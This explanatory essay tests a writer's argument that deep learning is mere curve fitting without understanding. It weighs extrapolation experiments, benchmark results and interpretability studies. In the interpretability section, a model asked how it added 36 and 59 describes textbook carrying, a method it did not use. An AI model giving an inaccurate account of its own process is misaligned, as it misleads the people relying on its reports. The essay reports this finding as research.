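# Chomba Bupe on the limits of deep learning: curve fitting, pattern matching and understanding

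## Bupe's writing before ChatGPT and the debate around it

Chomba Bupe is a technology entrepreneur who writes about machine learning for general readers. Their central claim is that deep learning, the technique behind modern image recognition and chatbots, fits curves to data and understands nothing. Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, which are programs with many adjustable numbers. A training procedure tunes these numbers until the program makes few errors on a set of examples. Curve fitting, a much older technique, means choosing a function that passes close to some known data points and using it in place of the data. Bupe's argument depends on whether deep learning is curve fitting on a very large scale, and on what would follow if it were.

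No Quora answer or essay that Bupe wrote before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 has been found, so their views from those years are unknown. The available posts date from February 2024 to January 2026.

The idea is older than those posts. Several prominent researchers argued versions of it in 2017 and 2018, when the most impressive neural networks labelled photographs and played board games. It is also unknown whether any of them influenced Bupe, but their arguments are a good introduction to the subject because they used similar words for rather different complaints.

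### How a network learns to classify pictures

Software that tells photographs of cats from photographs of dogs needs each photograph as numbers. A grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels becomes a list of 10,000 brightness values, called a vector, which is also a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions. In *The Theoretical Minimum (for Machine Learning)…And Why*, Ananthaswamy says linear algebra matters to machine learning because, once text, images or sounds are points, an algorithm can calculate the distance between two of them and treat it as a measure of similarity. This measure is crude for raw pixels, because shifting a photograph slightly to the left may move its point a long way even though it shows the same cat.

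Each unit in the network's first layer multiplies every number in the list by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total, such as replacing negative values with zero. The next layer does the same with the first layer's results. Without the nonlinear function, any number of layers could do no more than a single layer of weighted sums. The last layer produces a score for "cat" and a score for "dog", and a formula converts these into probabilities, say 0.6 and 0.4. The weights start out random, so the probabilities are useless at first.

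Training consists of changing the weights. Kautz, in *Machine Learning is Calculus Plus Linear Algebra*, describes the goal as learning a function *f* from an input space to an output space, where *f* comes from some family of allowed functions. For the cat-and-dog network, the family contains every function that some setting of the weights can produce. Choosing among them takes a measure of error, the loss. In Kautz's formulation, lightly tidied, it is

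L(f) = Σ |f(x), y| + λ r(f)

The sum runs over the training examples, each a picture *x* with its correct label *y*, and |f(x), y| is the distance between the network's output and that label. The second term is normally a penalty on complicated functions, weighted by λ. For classifiers, the "distance" is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. A cat photograph adds about 0.51 to the loss if the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.6, and about 0.01 if it gives 0.99.

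Calculus supplies the rest. For each weight, it gives the slope of the loss: how fast the loss would change if that weight rose a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

where η is the step size. If the slope for one weight is −0.2 and η is 0.1, the weight rises by 0.02, and that change alone lowers the loss by roughly 0.004. This is tiny, but the procedure adjusts every weight at once, perhaps millions of them, and repeats the adjustment many thousands of times. Nobody writes down a rule about ears or whiskers. Afterwards the programmer tries the network on labelled photographs held back from training, since a network that had merely memorised its examples would also have a low training loss.

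An example with one dimension shows what happens on new inputs more clearly than one with 10,000. Take four points on the curve y = x², (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9). The straight line that fits them with the least squared error is y = 3x − 1. At x = 1.5 the line gives 3.5 and the true value is 2.25, which is close enough for some purposes. At x = 10 the line gives 29 and the true value is 100. Estimating values between or near the known examples is called interpolation, and estimating values outside the range they cover is called extrapolation.

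A parabola fitted to the same four points recovers y = x² exactly, so its value at x = 10 is right. The data were identical, so the difference came from fitting a parabola instead of a line. Researchers call the built-in assumptions that make a learning method prefer one fitting function over others its inductive bias. A fitted curve can extrapolate well if this bias matches the world, but the examples alone may not show whether it does.

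Real inputs can also differ from the training data in ways that a number line doesn't capture well. Charcoal sketches and thermal camera images differ in kind from everything in the cat-and-dog network's training set, so they are out of distribution. A high score on held-back photographs from the original collection is weak evidence that the network can classify sketches.

### What the critics of 2017 and 2018 objected to

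Neural networks were popular in the 1980s, lost ground to other methods in the 1990s, and came back around 2010 under the name of deep learning, according to a set of Stanford lecture slides titled *Deep Learning*. Large gains followed. In a Quora answer that appears in KDnuggets' *Top Quora Data Science Writers and Their Best Advice, Updated* (2017), the computer vision researcher Zeeshan Zia recalled that object recognition had been advancing by 1 or 2 percentage points a year, then went from about 35% to above 65% on a standard test, Pascal VOC, in three or four years. Zia thought the celebration among academics was justified. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, also answered on Quora and was less enthusiastic. Etzioni wrote in *The Pitfalls of Deep Learning* that deep learning had been "incredibly successful" but was still merely a tool for sorting items into categories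 or for "nonlinear regression", which means fitting a curve that isn't a straight line.

The most detailed case for a limit came from François Chollet, a Google engineer and the author of Keras, a widely used library for building neural networks. *The limitations of deep learning* (Chollet, 2017) starts with a geometric description of how these networks work. Every input is a point in a space, and each layer applies a simple transformation to that space. Together the layers make one complicated transformation, much as a series of small hand movements will flatten a crumpled ball of paper. Gradient descent follows slopes, so the whole transformation has to be smooth and continuous.

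From this, Chollet drew two conditions for success: a continuous mapping from inputs to outputs must exist and be learnable, and the training examples must cover the input space densely. He argued that most computer programs fail the first condition for any network of practical size. (To give an example that is not Chollet's, a program that reports whether a whole number is odd or even changes its answer at every step, so a smooth curve through some of the answers is little help in predicting the rest.) If only the second condition fails, a network may work near its training examples and break elsewhere. He called this "local generalization" and contrasted it with the "extreme generalization" of people, who can handle new situations by reasoning about them.

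His main example was a moon landing. A network would need thousands or millions of trial launches to learn which launch settings work, while engineers write down the physics and succeed in one attempt or a few. For many tasks, a simulator that supplies the trials cheaply is a good answer to this argument. But somebody has to put the physics into the simulator, which rather supports Chollet's point about where the abstraction comes from.

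Chollet also used adversarial examples, inputs altered on purpose to make a network fail. The attacker keeps the network's weights fixed, rather than adjusting them as in training, and changes the picture's pixels by following the slope that raises the score for a chosen wrong label. A change too faint for a person to notice can turn "panda" into "gibbon". This is good evidence that the network's mapping differs from human perception, but weaker evidence for the essay's stronger claim that such models do not understand their input "in any human sense". Chollet based that claim on a separate premise, that human understanding rests on the experience of having a body that senses and moves, which the models lack. Building a network that resisted every adversarial picture would not refute that premise.

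Chollet made one testable prediction in the essay, that nobody could train a deep learning model to read a product description and produce the software, even with millions of descriptions paired with the matching source code. He wrote that anything requiring reasoning or long-term planning was also out of reach for deep learning models, "no matter how much data you throw ..." The prediction about software has failed, since systems built on neural networks now routinely write working programs from plain-language descriptions.

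It is less obvious which step of the argument was wrong, but it may have been the assumption that the network runs only once, straight from input to answer. A language model produces a small piece of text, adds it to its own input, and runs again, often thousands of times. Each run may be a smooth transformation of the kind he described, but the model selects a definite piece of text between runs, so the process as a whole is not smooth. If so, his account of a single run could be right, but his conclusion about what networks can do would not follow from it.

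Gary Marcus's *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) opened by asking whether deep learning was "approaching a wall". Marcus, a professor at New York University and a former head of AI at Uber, dated the field's transformation to 2012, when Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton published their results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. He set out ten concerns and concluded that deep learning needed other techniques alongside it to reach general intelligence. TechTalks' *The limits and challenges of deep learning* (2018) summarised the complaint for general readers. People learn broad, abstract relationships and can make decisions with little information, while deep learning systems are narrow and need a great deal of precise data. Even the best game-playing programs of the time had to learn each new game from scratch.

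Much of this overlaps with Chollet's argument, but the two cases would fail under different conditions. Chollet's rests on a claim about what a smooth mapping can represent, so a single clear counterexample would seriously weaken it. Marcus's list of ten shortcomings is harder to refute, and it is less clear what would refute it, since engineers might fix four of the ten without overturning his overall verdict. *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a paper-length discussion of Marcus's appraisal, credited the technique with great results in fields from medical imaging to particle physics, but raised the concern that its sudden success had left researchers blind to its pitfalls.

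In this debate, the phrase "curve fitting" comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his mathematical work on cause and effect. AI Singapore's *AI and Curve Fitting* quotes Pearl as saying that work in deep learning was stuck "on the level of associations". However skilfully someone manipulates the data, he said, "it's still a curve-fitting exercise, albeit complex and nontrivial". "Level" refers to Pearl's hierarchy of questions. The lowest level covers questions about what tends to go with what. Above it are questions about what would happen if someone intervened, and then questions about what would have happened had things gone differently.

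A hypothetical example shows why the levels matter. A hospital has 100 mild cases of a disease and 100 severe ones, and its doctors give a drug to 80 of the severe patients and 20 of the mild ones. Among mild patients, 95% recover with the drug and 90% without it. Among severe patients, 50% recover with the drug and 40% without it. The drug helps both groups, yet across all patients 59% recover with it and 80% without it.

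| | Recovered, of 100 patients |
|---|---|
| Took the drug | 59 |
| Did not take the drug | 80 |

A curve fitted to these totals accurately describes this hospital, where patients on the drug recover less often. But someone who used it to decide whether to prescribe the drug would make the wrong choice, because 72.5% of patients would recover if everyone took the drug and 65% if nobody did. Ten million more records of the same sort would only make the figures of 59 and 80 more precise.

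Chollet's local generalization improves as the examples become denser, at least near the examples, but more data of the same kind doesn't reduce Pearl's problem, which arises even for inputs in the middle of the training set. If the hospital had recorded how ill each patient was, an analyst could compare like with like and get the right answer, but only by assuming something the records don't contain, that severity affects who gets the drug and not the reverse. Marcus shared part of this worry, listing among his ten concerns that deep learning could not by itself tell causation from correlation.

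Pearl's point is strongest for observational data. If the hospital had assigned the drug by coin toss, the same curve fitting would have estimated the drug's effect correctly, because the toss would have removed the link between severity and treatment. So the limit he described comes at least as much from how the data are collected as from neural networks.

Others objected to the statistical vocabulary. Windows on Theory's *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* argues that a purely statistical view of deep learning misses crucial aspects of its success, and that researchers apply the old terms to a radically different process. The post starts from the difference between fitting a model to explain something and fitting one to predict it. This is a fair warning against taking "curve fitting" to mean drawing a straight line through a scatter of points. But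 it does little to answer Pearl, who had already granted that the exercise was complex and nontrivial, and whose complaint was about which questions a fitted curve can answer.

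## The argument that deep learning is curve fitting

Bupe has made the curve-fitting argument in pieces, in threads from April 2024 to January 2026. In logical order rather than by date, the premises are these:

- Deep learning models fit functions to data (7 May 2024).
- Universal approximation, a theorem that people often cite for the power of neural networks, holds only inside a region (24 April 2024).
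- Networks divide space with hyperplanes and so fail out of distribution (14 November 2024).
- Infinitely many functions fit the same data, and "Interpolation is not intelligence" (12 January 2026).

The first premise is hardly disputed, since it describes how training works. Chollet likewise calls deep learning models "big, parametric curves" in the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. The other three premises are about what is wrong with fitting, and each needs to be checked separately.

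### Universal approximation inside a region

The theorem concerns a continuous function f on a closed and bounded region K. For any tolerance ε > 0, however small, there is a neural network g with

|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in K.

Bupe's proof uses a lookup table. For example, a table for f(x) = x² between 0 and 1 could divide the interval into ten equal bins and store the value of x² at each bin's midpoint. The first bin holds 0.05² = 0.0025 and the last holds 0.95² = 0.9025. For any x, the table returns the number stored for its bin. The largest error is 0.0975, at x = 1, where the table returns 0.9025 instead of 1. That error falls to about 0.01 with a hundred bins and about 0.001 with a thousand.

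Michael Nielsen builds the same table out of network units in *A visual proof that neural nets can compute any function*, a chapter of his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. A unit with a very large weight w and a bias b (a constant added to the weighted input) jumps from 0 to 1 at x = −b/w. For example, a weight of 1,000 and a bias of −900 put the jump at x = 0.9. A jump up at 0.9 and a jump down at 1.0, both scaled to a height of 0.9025, make the table's last bin.

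At x = 2 the true value is 4. The network returns 0.9025 if the builder leaves out the final downward jump, because the last bin then extends forever, and 0 if the builder keeps it. Both versions satisfy the theorem, and using a thousand bins would only change 0.9025 to 0.999. Mathematicians have extended the theorem to unbounded regions for some functions, such as those that approach zero far from the origin, but x² isn't one of them, so Bupe is right about what the theorem covers.

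The theorem guarantees nothing outside K, but it doesn't prove that a network fails there. The parabola fitted to four points of x² was right at x = 10, though no approximation theorem guaranteed that. *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026) therefore goes too far when it concludes that "a network knows nothing outside the support of the data".

The lookup table also poorly describes what training produces. With ten bins per input, a table needs 100 cells for two inputs and 10 to the power of 10,000 cells for an image of 10,000 pixels. Any collection of photographs could fill only a tiny fraction of those cells. A classifier that labels new photographs correctly must therefore generalize from cells with examples to cells without them. Nielsen himself calls the construction "certainly not a practical prescription".

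### Hyperplanes and straight lines

Bupe's hyperplane premise goes further, because it offers a reason for networks to fail. A ReLU is a unit that replaces negative totals with zero, so it switches on where its total crosses zero. With one input this happens at a point, with two inputs along a straight line, and with more inputs along a hyperplane, the flat equivalent in higher dimensions. Together the units divide the input space into regions, and within each region the output changes at a constant rate in any given direction. Because there are finitely many regions, some of them extend forever, with the same slopes throughout. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves, under certain assumptions about training, that the predictions of a two-layer ReLU network quickly become linear along any direction from the origin.

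Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained three small networks on x² between −3 and 3, each with one hidden layer of 64 units. All three fitted the curve almost exactly within that range. Beyond x = 3, the ReLU network should continue roughly along the line 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6 (the true value is 36) and 591 at x = 100 (the true value is 10,000). The network of sigmoid units, which flatten out at both ends, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The third network used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models, and returned about 1,100 at x = 200 instead of 40,000.

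But a ReLU network trained on |x|, over an interval that includes the corner at zero, extrapolated with essentially zero error. The function consists of two straight pieces, so the network can extrapolate correctly by continuing them. Rocha and colleagues conclude that deep learning fails to extrapolate functions that are not made of flat pieces, which is a narrower claim than saying it can't extrapolate. They add that the training data must include every corner. A network trained on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth won't produce the other forty-seven.

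Because a ReLU network fits data with pieces of hyperplanes, it continues in straight lines outside the range of its training data. Whether this counts as failure depends on whether the real relationship is also linear there. Extrapolation also depends on the architecture. According to *Hadamard product in deep learning* (2025), a survey of networks that multiply their internal values together, polynomial networks can extrapolate to some nonlinear functions.

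Applying the premise to pictures raises a further problem. A charcoal sketch isn't far out along any axis, since its pixels lie between black and white like those of any photograph, so endless outer regions don't explain why a classifier might get it wrong. Outputs also don't always become extreme. Kang and colleagues, whose results Rocha and colleagues discuss, found across eight data sets that as inputs became stranger, networks with high-dimensional inputs tended towards a constant answer close to the best single guess for the training data. Such networks still fail to work out the right answer, but not because they follow an endless slope. Bupe's last premise better explains errors on sketches.

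### Infinitely many functions fit the same data

Suppose the data are three points, (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The function f(x) = x passes through all of them. So does

g(x) = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2),

because the added product is zero at 0, 1 and 2. At x = 3, f gives 3 and g gives 9. Multiplying the product by a constant c gives 3 + 6c, so some function fits the data perfectly and takes any value one likes at x = 3.

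This is correct, but the two functions also disagree between the points. At x = 1.5, f gives 1.5 and g gives 1.125, and a larger c widens that gap too. If the existence of other functions that fit the same points ruled out extrapolation, it would rule out interpolation as well, and nobody in this debate denies that networks interpolate.

People face the same problem. Someone who sees 0, 1, 2 and expects 3 has no more data than the network. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) connects this to David Hume's problem of induction, which asks what justifies reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. It also credits the computer scientist Tom Mitchell with proving that a learner without any inductive bias can't do better than memorising. So the disagreement has to be about which biases networks have and whether they suit the world.

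There are others besides smoothness. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues for letting a model represent almost anything while biasing it towards simple solutions, which he calls a soft inductive bias. His running example is a polynomial with a penalty that grows with the power of x. If the penalty is the sum of 2ʲwⱼ², where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ, then f(x) = x has a penalty of 2. Multiplied out, g is x³ − 3x² + 3x, which has a penalty of 18 + 36 + 8 = 62. Both fit the three points perfectly, so the penalty selects f. Neural networks have no explicit penalty of this kind, but Wilson cites evidence that they too favour functions with short descriptions, and that larger networks often do so more strongly.

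He connects this to a guarantee. For errors between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected error ≤ training error + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

where n is the number of examples and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the learned function. With K = 1,000, n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the second term is about 0.083. A model that compresses this well can't do much worse on new examples than on old ones, however many parameters it has. Wilson reports a real case in which researchers bounded the error of a network with millions of parameters at 16.6% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

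This is a good answer to the claim that fitting with so many parameters must amount to memorising. But the guarantee only covers new examples from the same source as the training data, so it doesn't extend to out-of-distribution inputs.

### Tests outside the training range

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, tested how much the built-in assumptions matter. They trained a network on the sine curve between −π and π, where a polynomial can match the curve to within about 1%. They then tested it between π and 3π, where the polynomial and the sine curve diverge widely. A second, identical network received sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x. Both networks had an error of 0.3% inside the training range. Outside it, the first network's error was 155.9%, while the second's stayed at 0.3%.

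Giving a network sin x and asking for sin x is rather close to giving it the answer. The same paper has less artificial tests:

| Task | Training data | New data | Network on raw inputs | With suitable assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a planet's orbital period | 1,881 planets close to their stars | 481 planets farther out | 79.0% error | 3.8% error |
| Detect tumours in tissue images | Three hospitals | Another hospital | AUC 0.754 | AUC 0.984 |

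AUC is the probability that the network scores a random tumour image above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing. It was about 0.998 on images from the three original hospitals. The type of network stayed the same, and the improvement at the new hospital came from correcting for the way laboratories stain tissue. For the planets, the researchers took logarithms of the distance and the star's mass and fitted a straight line, which recovers Kepler's third law. Good inputs weren't enough for a network, which still had an error of 60.9% when given the same logarithms.

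These results support Bupe's last premise, since performance on the training range was a poor guide to performance elsewhere. But they cast some doubt on the idea that only a person can supply the missing assumption. TimesFM, a forecasting model already trained on other time series, continued the sine curve with an error of 8.9% and no special inputs. It had apparently learned from its earlier data to favor patterns that repeat. When the data came from the polynomial instead, it wrongly continued them as a sine wave, as many people would.

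More computing power has had mixed effects. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) tested transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on writing short programs. The gap between interpolation and extrapolation widened as the models grew when new cases were defined by the programs' syntax, but stayed small at every size when new cases were defined by what the programs do. The out-of-distribution problems that the models solved were closer to the training data than the ones they failed.

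### What counts as interpolation

"Interpolation is not intelligence" also assumes that networks interpolate. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and two co-authors denied this in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021). They counted a new input as interpolation only if it falls within the convex hull of the training examples. For points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. They argued that in data with more than 100 dimensions, new inputs almost never fall within the hull.

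The reason is that the number of examples needed grows rapidly with the number of dimensions. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a new point will probably fall outside the hull unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d examples, which is 11 trillion at d = 100. The same pattern appeared inside a trained image network. When only 10 of the network's 512 internal values were used, 90% of test images from the ImageNet collection fell within the hull of the training images. That share dropped to 26% with 20 values and 1% with 30. The paper concludes that working models extrapolate all the time, and that the hull is a poor guide to how well a model will perform.

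Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepted the geometric result but disputed the conclusion drawn from it. He compressed the last hidden layer of several image classifiers from 128 values to 8 or even 4, with almost no loss of accuracy. In that smaller space, most test images lay within the hull. He also found that closeness to training examples predicted accuracy better than whether an image lay inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues had already warned that compression can make points appear to be inside the hull when they aren't. That is less of a concern here because the networks classified images almost as accurately after compression. However, the tests covered only handwritten digits and small photographs.

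Both sides may be right under their own definitions. Bupe's slogan doesn't apply to image networks if interpolation means lying within the hull of the raw pixels. It does apply if interpolation means staying near known examples in a space the network has learned, but then learning that space is a large part of the achievement. Wilson gives the example of judging the angle of a turned face. Two faces at the same angle may have very different pixels, but a network can learn to represent them as similar, then predict a 60-degree turn after seeing only distant angles. This could be called interpolation, but that wouldn't imply it was easy.

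There may also be a kind of generalising that is neither interpolation nor extrapolation. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, uses "hyperpolation" for estimates outside the subspace that contains all the data, such as estimating a value in a field using only measurements taken along a straight road beside it. He suggests that a limited ability to do this is closely connected to a lack of fundamental creativity in AI systems, which is a more specific criticism than Bupe's slogan.

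### The missing premise

Even if Bupe's premises all hold, with these corrections, it doesn't follow that deep learning models lack understanding. Engineers make a model by fitting a function, but the conclusion is about whether the finished model understands. Almost any process counts as computing a function. Nielsen's examples in Neural Networks and Deep Learning include naming a piece of music from a short sample and translating Chinese into English. A human translator also turns Chinese text into English, and nobody takes this as evidence that the translator doesn't understand Chinese.

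The argument needs a further premise about what understanding requires and why fitting can't produce it. Rocha and colleagues offer a candidate in their work on generalisation. They hold that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes something "structurally equivalent" to the process that generated the data. If understanding requires this too, a network that merely approximates x² doesn't understand squaring. But the network that learned |x| meets this standard, and it learned by fitting. The standard is also very strict. Newton's law of gravity is an approximation that breaks down in strong gravitational fields, but it would be odd to say that Newton therefore understood nothing about the tides.

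A looser standard that allowed good approximations of the right structure would be more plausible. But knowing that a model came from curve fitting wouldn't be enough to tell whether it met that standard. Someone would have to examine the particular model or test it on cases where the right structure and a superficial fit give different answers.

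## From curve fitting to the claim that AI models do not understand

In posts from 2024 and 2025, Bupe argued that predicting data doesn't recover the rules behind it, that language models look answers up, and that the evidence of models planning ahead is weak. These claims are about what particular kinds of AI model have failed to learn, so unlike the general argument from curve fitting, they can hold for one model and fail for another. Researchers have run experiments relevant to each claim.

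### Predicting data without finding its rules

On 16 and 18 February 2024, Bupe wrote about Sora, an OpenAI system that generates video from written descriptions. Such a system learns to produce frames that resemble real footage. Bupe argued that this kind of prediction does not recover the rules governing the scenes in the footage, and returned to the point on 12 July 2025.

They compare this with planetary motion and Einstein. In the 17th century Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses. This predicts their positions very well, but it doesn't explain why the orbits are ellipses or how a stone falls. Newton's law of gravitation explains both. Einstein later replaced Newton's force with the curvature of space and time, yet the two theories predict almost the same positions for the planets. The best-known difference is in Mercury's orbit, which rotates about a hundredth of a degree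 per century more than Newton's theory predicts. So someone could fit the planets' positions almost perfectly and still have little idea which theory was right.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this idea on simulated orbits. They trained a transformer on 10 million solar systems, each represented as a list of positions at regular intervals, to predict the next position. On systems outside the training data, its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position.

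The researchers then asked the model for forces instead of positions. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They trained the model further on examples of the correct force and had it predict the rest. This should have been easy if the model had organised what it knew about orbits around Newton's law, but the predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas to match a set of numbers found a different law of gravitation in each of five samples. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which distance plays no part. When a simple method received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

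One possible objection is that a planet's mass can hardly be inferred from its positions, since a light planet and a heavy one follow nearly the same orbit around a much heavier star. Vafa and colleagues addressed this by supplying two correct forces for each test system, so that only the distance still varied within a system. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses. The resulting formula, F ∝ m₁/exp(r), is still wrong, although the force does weaken with distance.

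Their experiments with Othello, a board game played with discs on 64 squares, give a better idea of what such models learn instead. Models trained only on lists of moves picked a legal next move more than 99% of the time. When the researchers trained one further to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong in a way that left the same moves legal. It had apparently learned about as much of the board as predicting legal moves required.

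But the training on moves taught something reusable. After further training, a transformer that had first learned to predict moves could tell which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from scratch.

The paper also reports a test of three commercial language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on five solar systems. For each system, the researchers gave the models 450 positions and 10 force values, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, even though the models had trained on plenty of text about physics. The test was small, and the models are now more than a year old.

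I think this evidence is good support for a modest version of Bupe's claim, that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a model has found the underlying rule. But the evidence doesn't show that fitting never finds the rule. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a neural network trained on orbits, after building his laws of motion into the network.

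The evidence on video models is broader but less precise. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, report that Google DeepMind's Veo 3 can do many things that nobody explicitly trained it to do, such as detecting edges, simulating the use of tools and solving mazes. A system that had learned only the surface appearance of its training footage would probably not manage that range. But footage from the web may well include tools and mazes, and a model could produce a convincing video of a falling ball without having learned anything like a law of gravity. Settling the question would take a test closer to the orbit experiment, where the researchers asked for a quantity that the training data never showed.

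### Looking answers up

On 4 February 2025, Bupe discussed giving language models IQ tests. A person's score is informative partly because the person hasn't seen the questions before, but a model may have trained on many similar puzzles and their solutions. Bupe thinks language models look answers up, and proposed comparing them with a baseline that searches the training data.

Such a baseline might be a search program that takes each test question, finds the most similar question in the training data and returns the answer given there. If the program got 28 of 40 questions right and the model got 30, the model's score would be weak evidence of reasoning. If the program got only 5, lookup would not explain the model's 30 well.

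This is a sensible control, but companies seldom publish their training data, and the result would depend on the kind of search. A program that finds only exact matches is very easy for a model to beat. One that finds a similar puzzle and adapts its solution to the new numbers already does some of what Bupe says the models don't do.

Another approach is to ask questions whose answers nobody has published. Language models did badly on hard questions of this sort when Bupe wrote the post. That month, Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025) reported in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* that models failed to solve most of the research-level problems in their new collection.

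*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reported a very different result 20 months later with another collection. Specialists contributed 50 unpublished problems, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them when it could run code and search the web, and 46 without web search.

One problem is to calculate the Page time, a quantity from black hole theory, in four-dimensional spacetime. A published paper solves a similar problem in five dimensions. The solver has to adapt the paper's equations and write a program to solve them, taking care at the end points, where ordinary numerical methods fail. One of the paper's authors needed about a day. GPT-6 Astra got the right answer. Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, got the wrong answer because they used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, which is how a system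 that looks answers up would fail.

Some of its other answers are even harder to explain as lookup. The researchers at first marked several of them wrong, then found that the specialists' solutions contained subtle errors and the model was right. Some contributors had used AI tools on their problems, so the researchers couldn't rule out that solutions had leaked, but a model that had seen a faulty solution would presumably have repeated its errors.

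The models still relied heavily on memory. Chandra and colleagues infer from the small effect of removing web search that the leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. They also describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which known techniques extend a known result. The one problem that no model solved gives a curve and asks for a differential equation that would produce it. That is rather like finding the rule behind some data, but the intended solution depends partly on a play on the wording, so I wouldn't read much into the models' failure.

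Changing the conditions of a known problem is another good test, because a stored answer will then usually be wrong. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, gave five models 63 problems based on published physics results and 43 with modified theoretical conditions. Scores ranged from 49% to 68% on the published results and from 19% to 74% on the modified problems, which the models attempted without outside help. So at least one model did at least 30 points worse on the modified problems, as we would expect if it were looking up answers, and at least one did better on them. The two sets may differ in difficulty, but a single verdict on all language models looks too broad.

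Researchers can also examine the inside of a model for signs of lookup. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. They worked with features, patterns of activity inside the network that tend to accompany a particular concept. One group of features estimates that the total is near 92. Another group, which the researchers call "lookup table" features, matches a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 to a total ending in 5. Together, the two groups produce 95.

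Bupe is right that the model uses a lookup table, but the table covers single digits, as it does for most people, and the model combines it with an estimate to add larger numbers. The model also uses the table outside arithmetic exercises. The same feature was active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the textbook method of carrying the 1, which it had not used, so its explanation probably came from texts about arithmetic.

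Better evidence for Bupe comes from tasks without a checkable answer. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies with agents, models that can run programs and carry out long tasks. The agents received the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. This fits the idea that current models are much better at applying known methods than at finding new ones. It is weaker evidence that they look answers up, since most people would also fail at this task for other reasons.

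These physics results and case studies came out after Bupe's latest available post, so it is unknown whether their view has changed.

### Planning a rhyme

On 30 March 2025, Bupe wrote that the evidence for planning in language models was weak. Three days earlier, Anthropic had published an experiment on rhyme as part of the study that traced the addition. The researchers had set out to show that the model didn't plan, according to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

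Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model didn't wait until the end of the line to pick a rhyme, though a model that writes one word at a time could do so.

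They then altered those features. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which doesn't rhyme. In a sample of 25 poems, adding a word made the line end with that word 70% of the time. The words earlier in the line changed too. In a poem about boxes of books, the second line had begun "Stacked to the ceiling", and with "green" added it became "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green".

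Bupe's explanation uses an encoder, which turns an input into an internal representation, and a decoder, which produces an output from that representation. For the couplet, this would mean that the representation of the first line already contains information about likely rhymes, and that the network decodes the second line from it.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that finding "rabbit" at the line break is enough to show planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) make a similar point in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, using a model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Researchers could probably read its future outputs from its internal state, but the task requires no planning. Hanna and Ameisen therefore say a model is planning only if the internal representation causes the later word and also shapes the words in between so that the later word fits.

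The couplet experiment meets the condition about causing the later word. In the examples Lindsey and colleagues give, it also seems to meet the condition about the words in between. Bupe's account is consistent with this, because changing a representation should change what a decoder produces from it. But the account then describes how the planning works and gives no reason to deny that it happened. If the network writes "like a" because its representation already contains "rabbit", it is choosing earlier words to suit a later one. Bupe could reply that real planning requires more, such as drafting several lines and rejecting the worse ones, and the experiment contains no evidence of that.

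Bupe's point about the amount of evidence was stronger. In March 2025 the evidence came from one model, studied by the company that built it, and the researchers had found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Later studies of other models have had mixed results.

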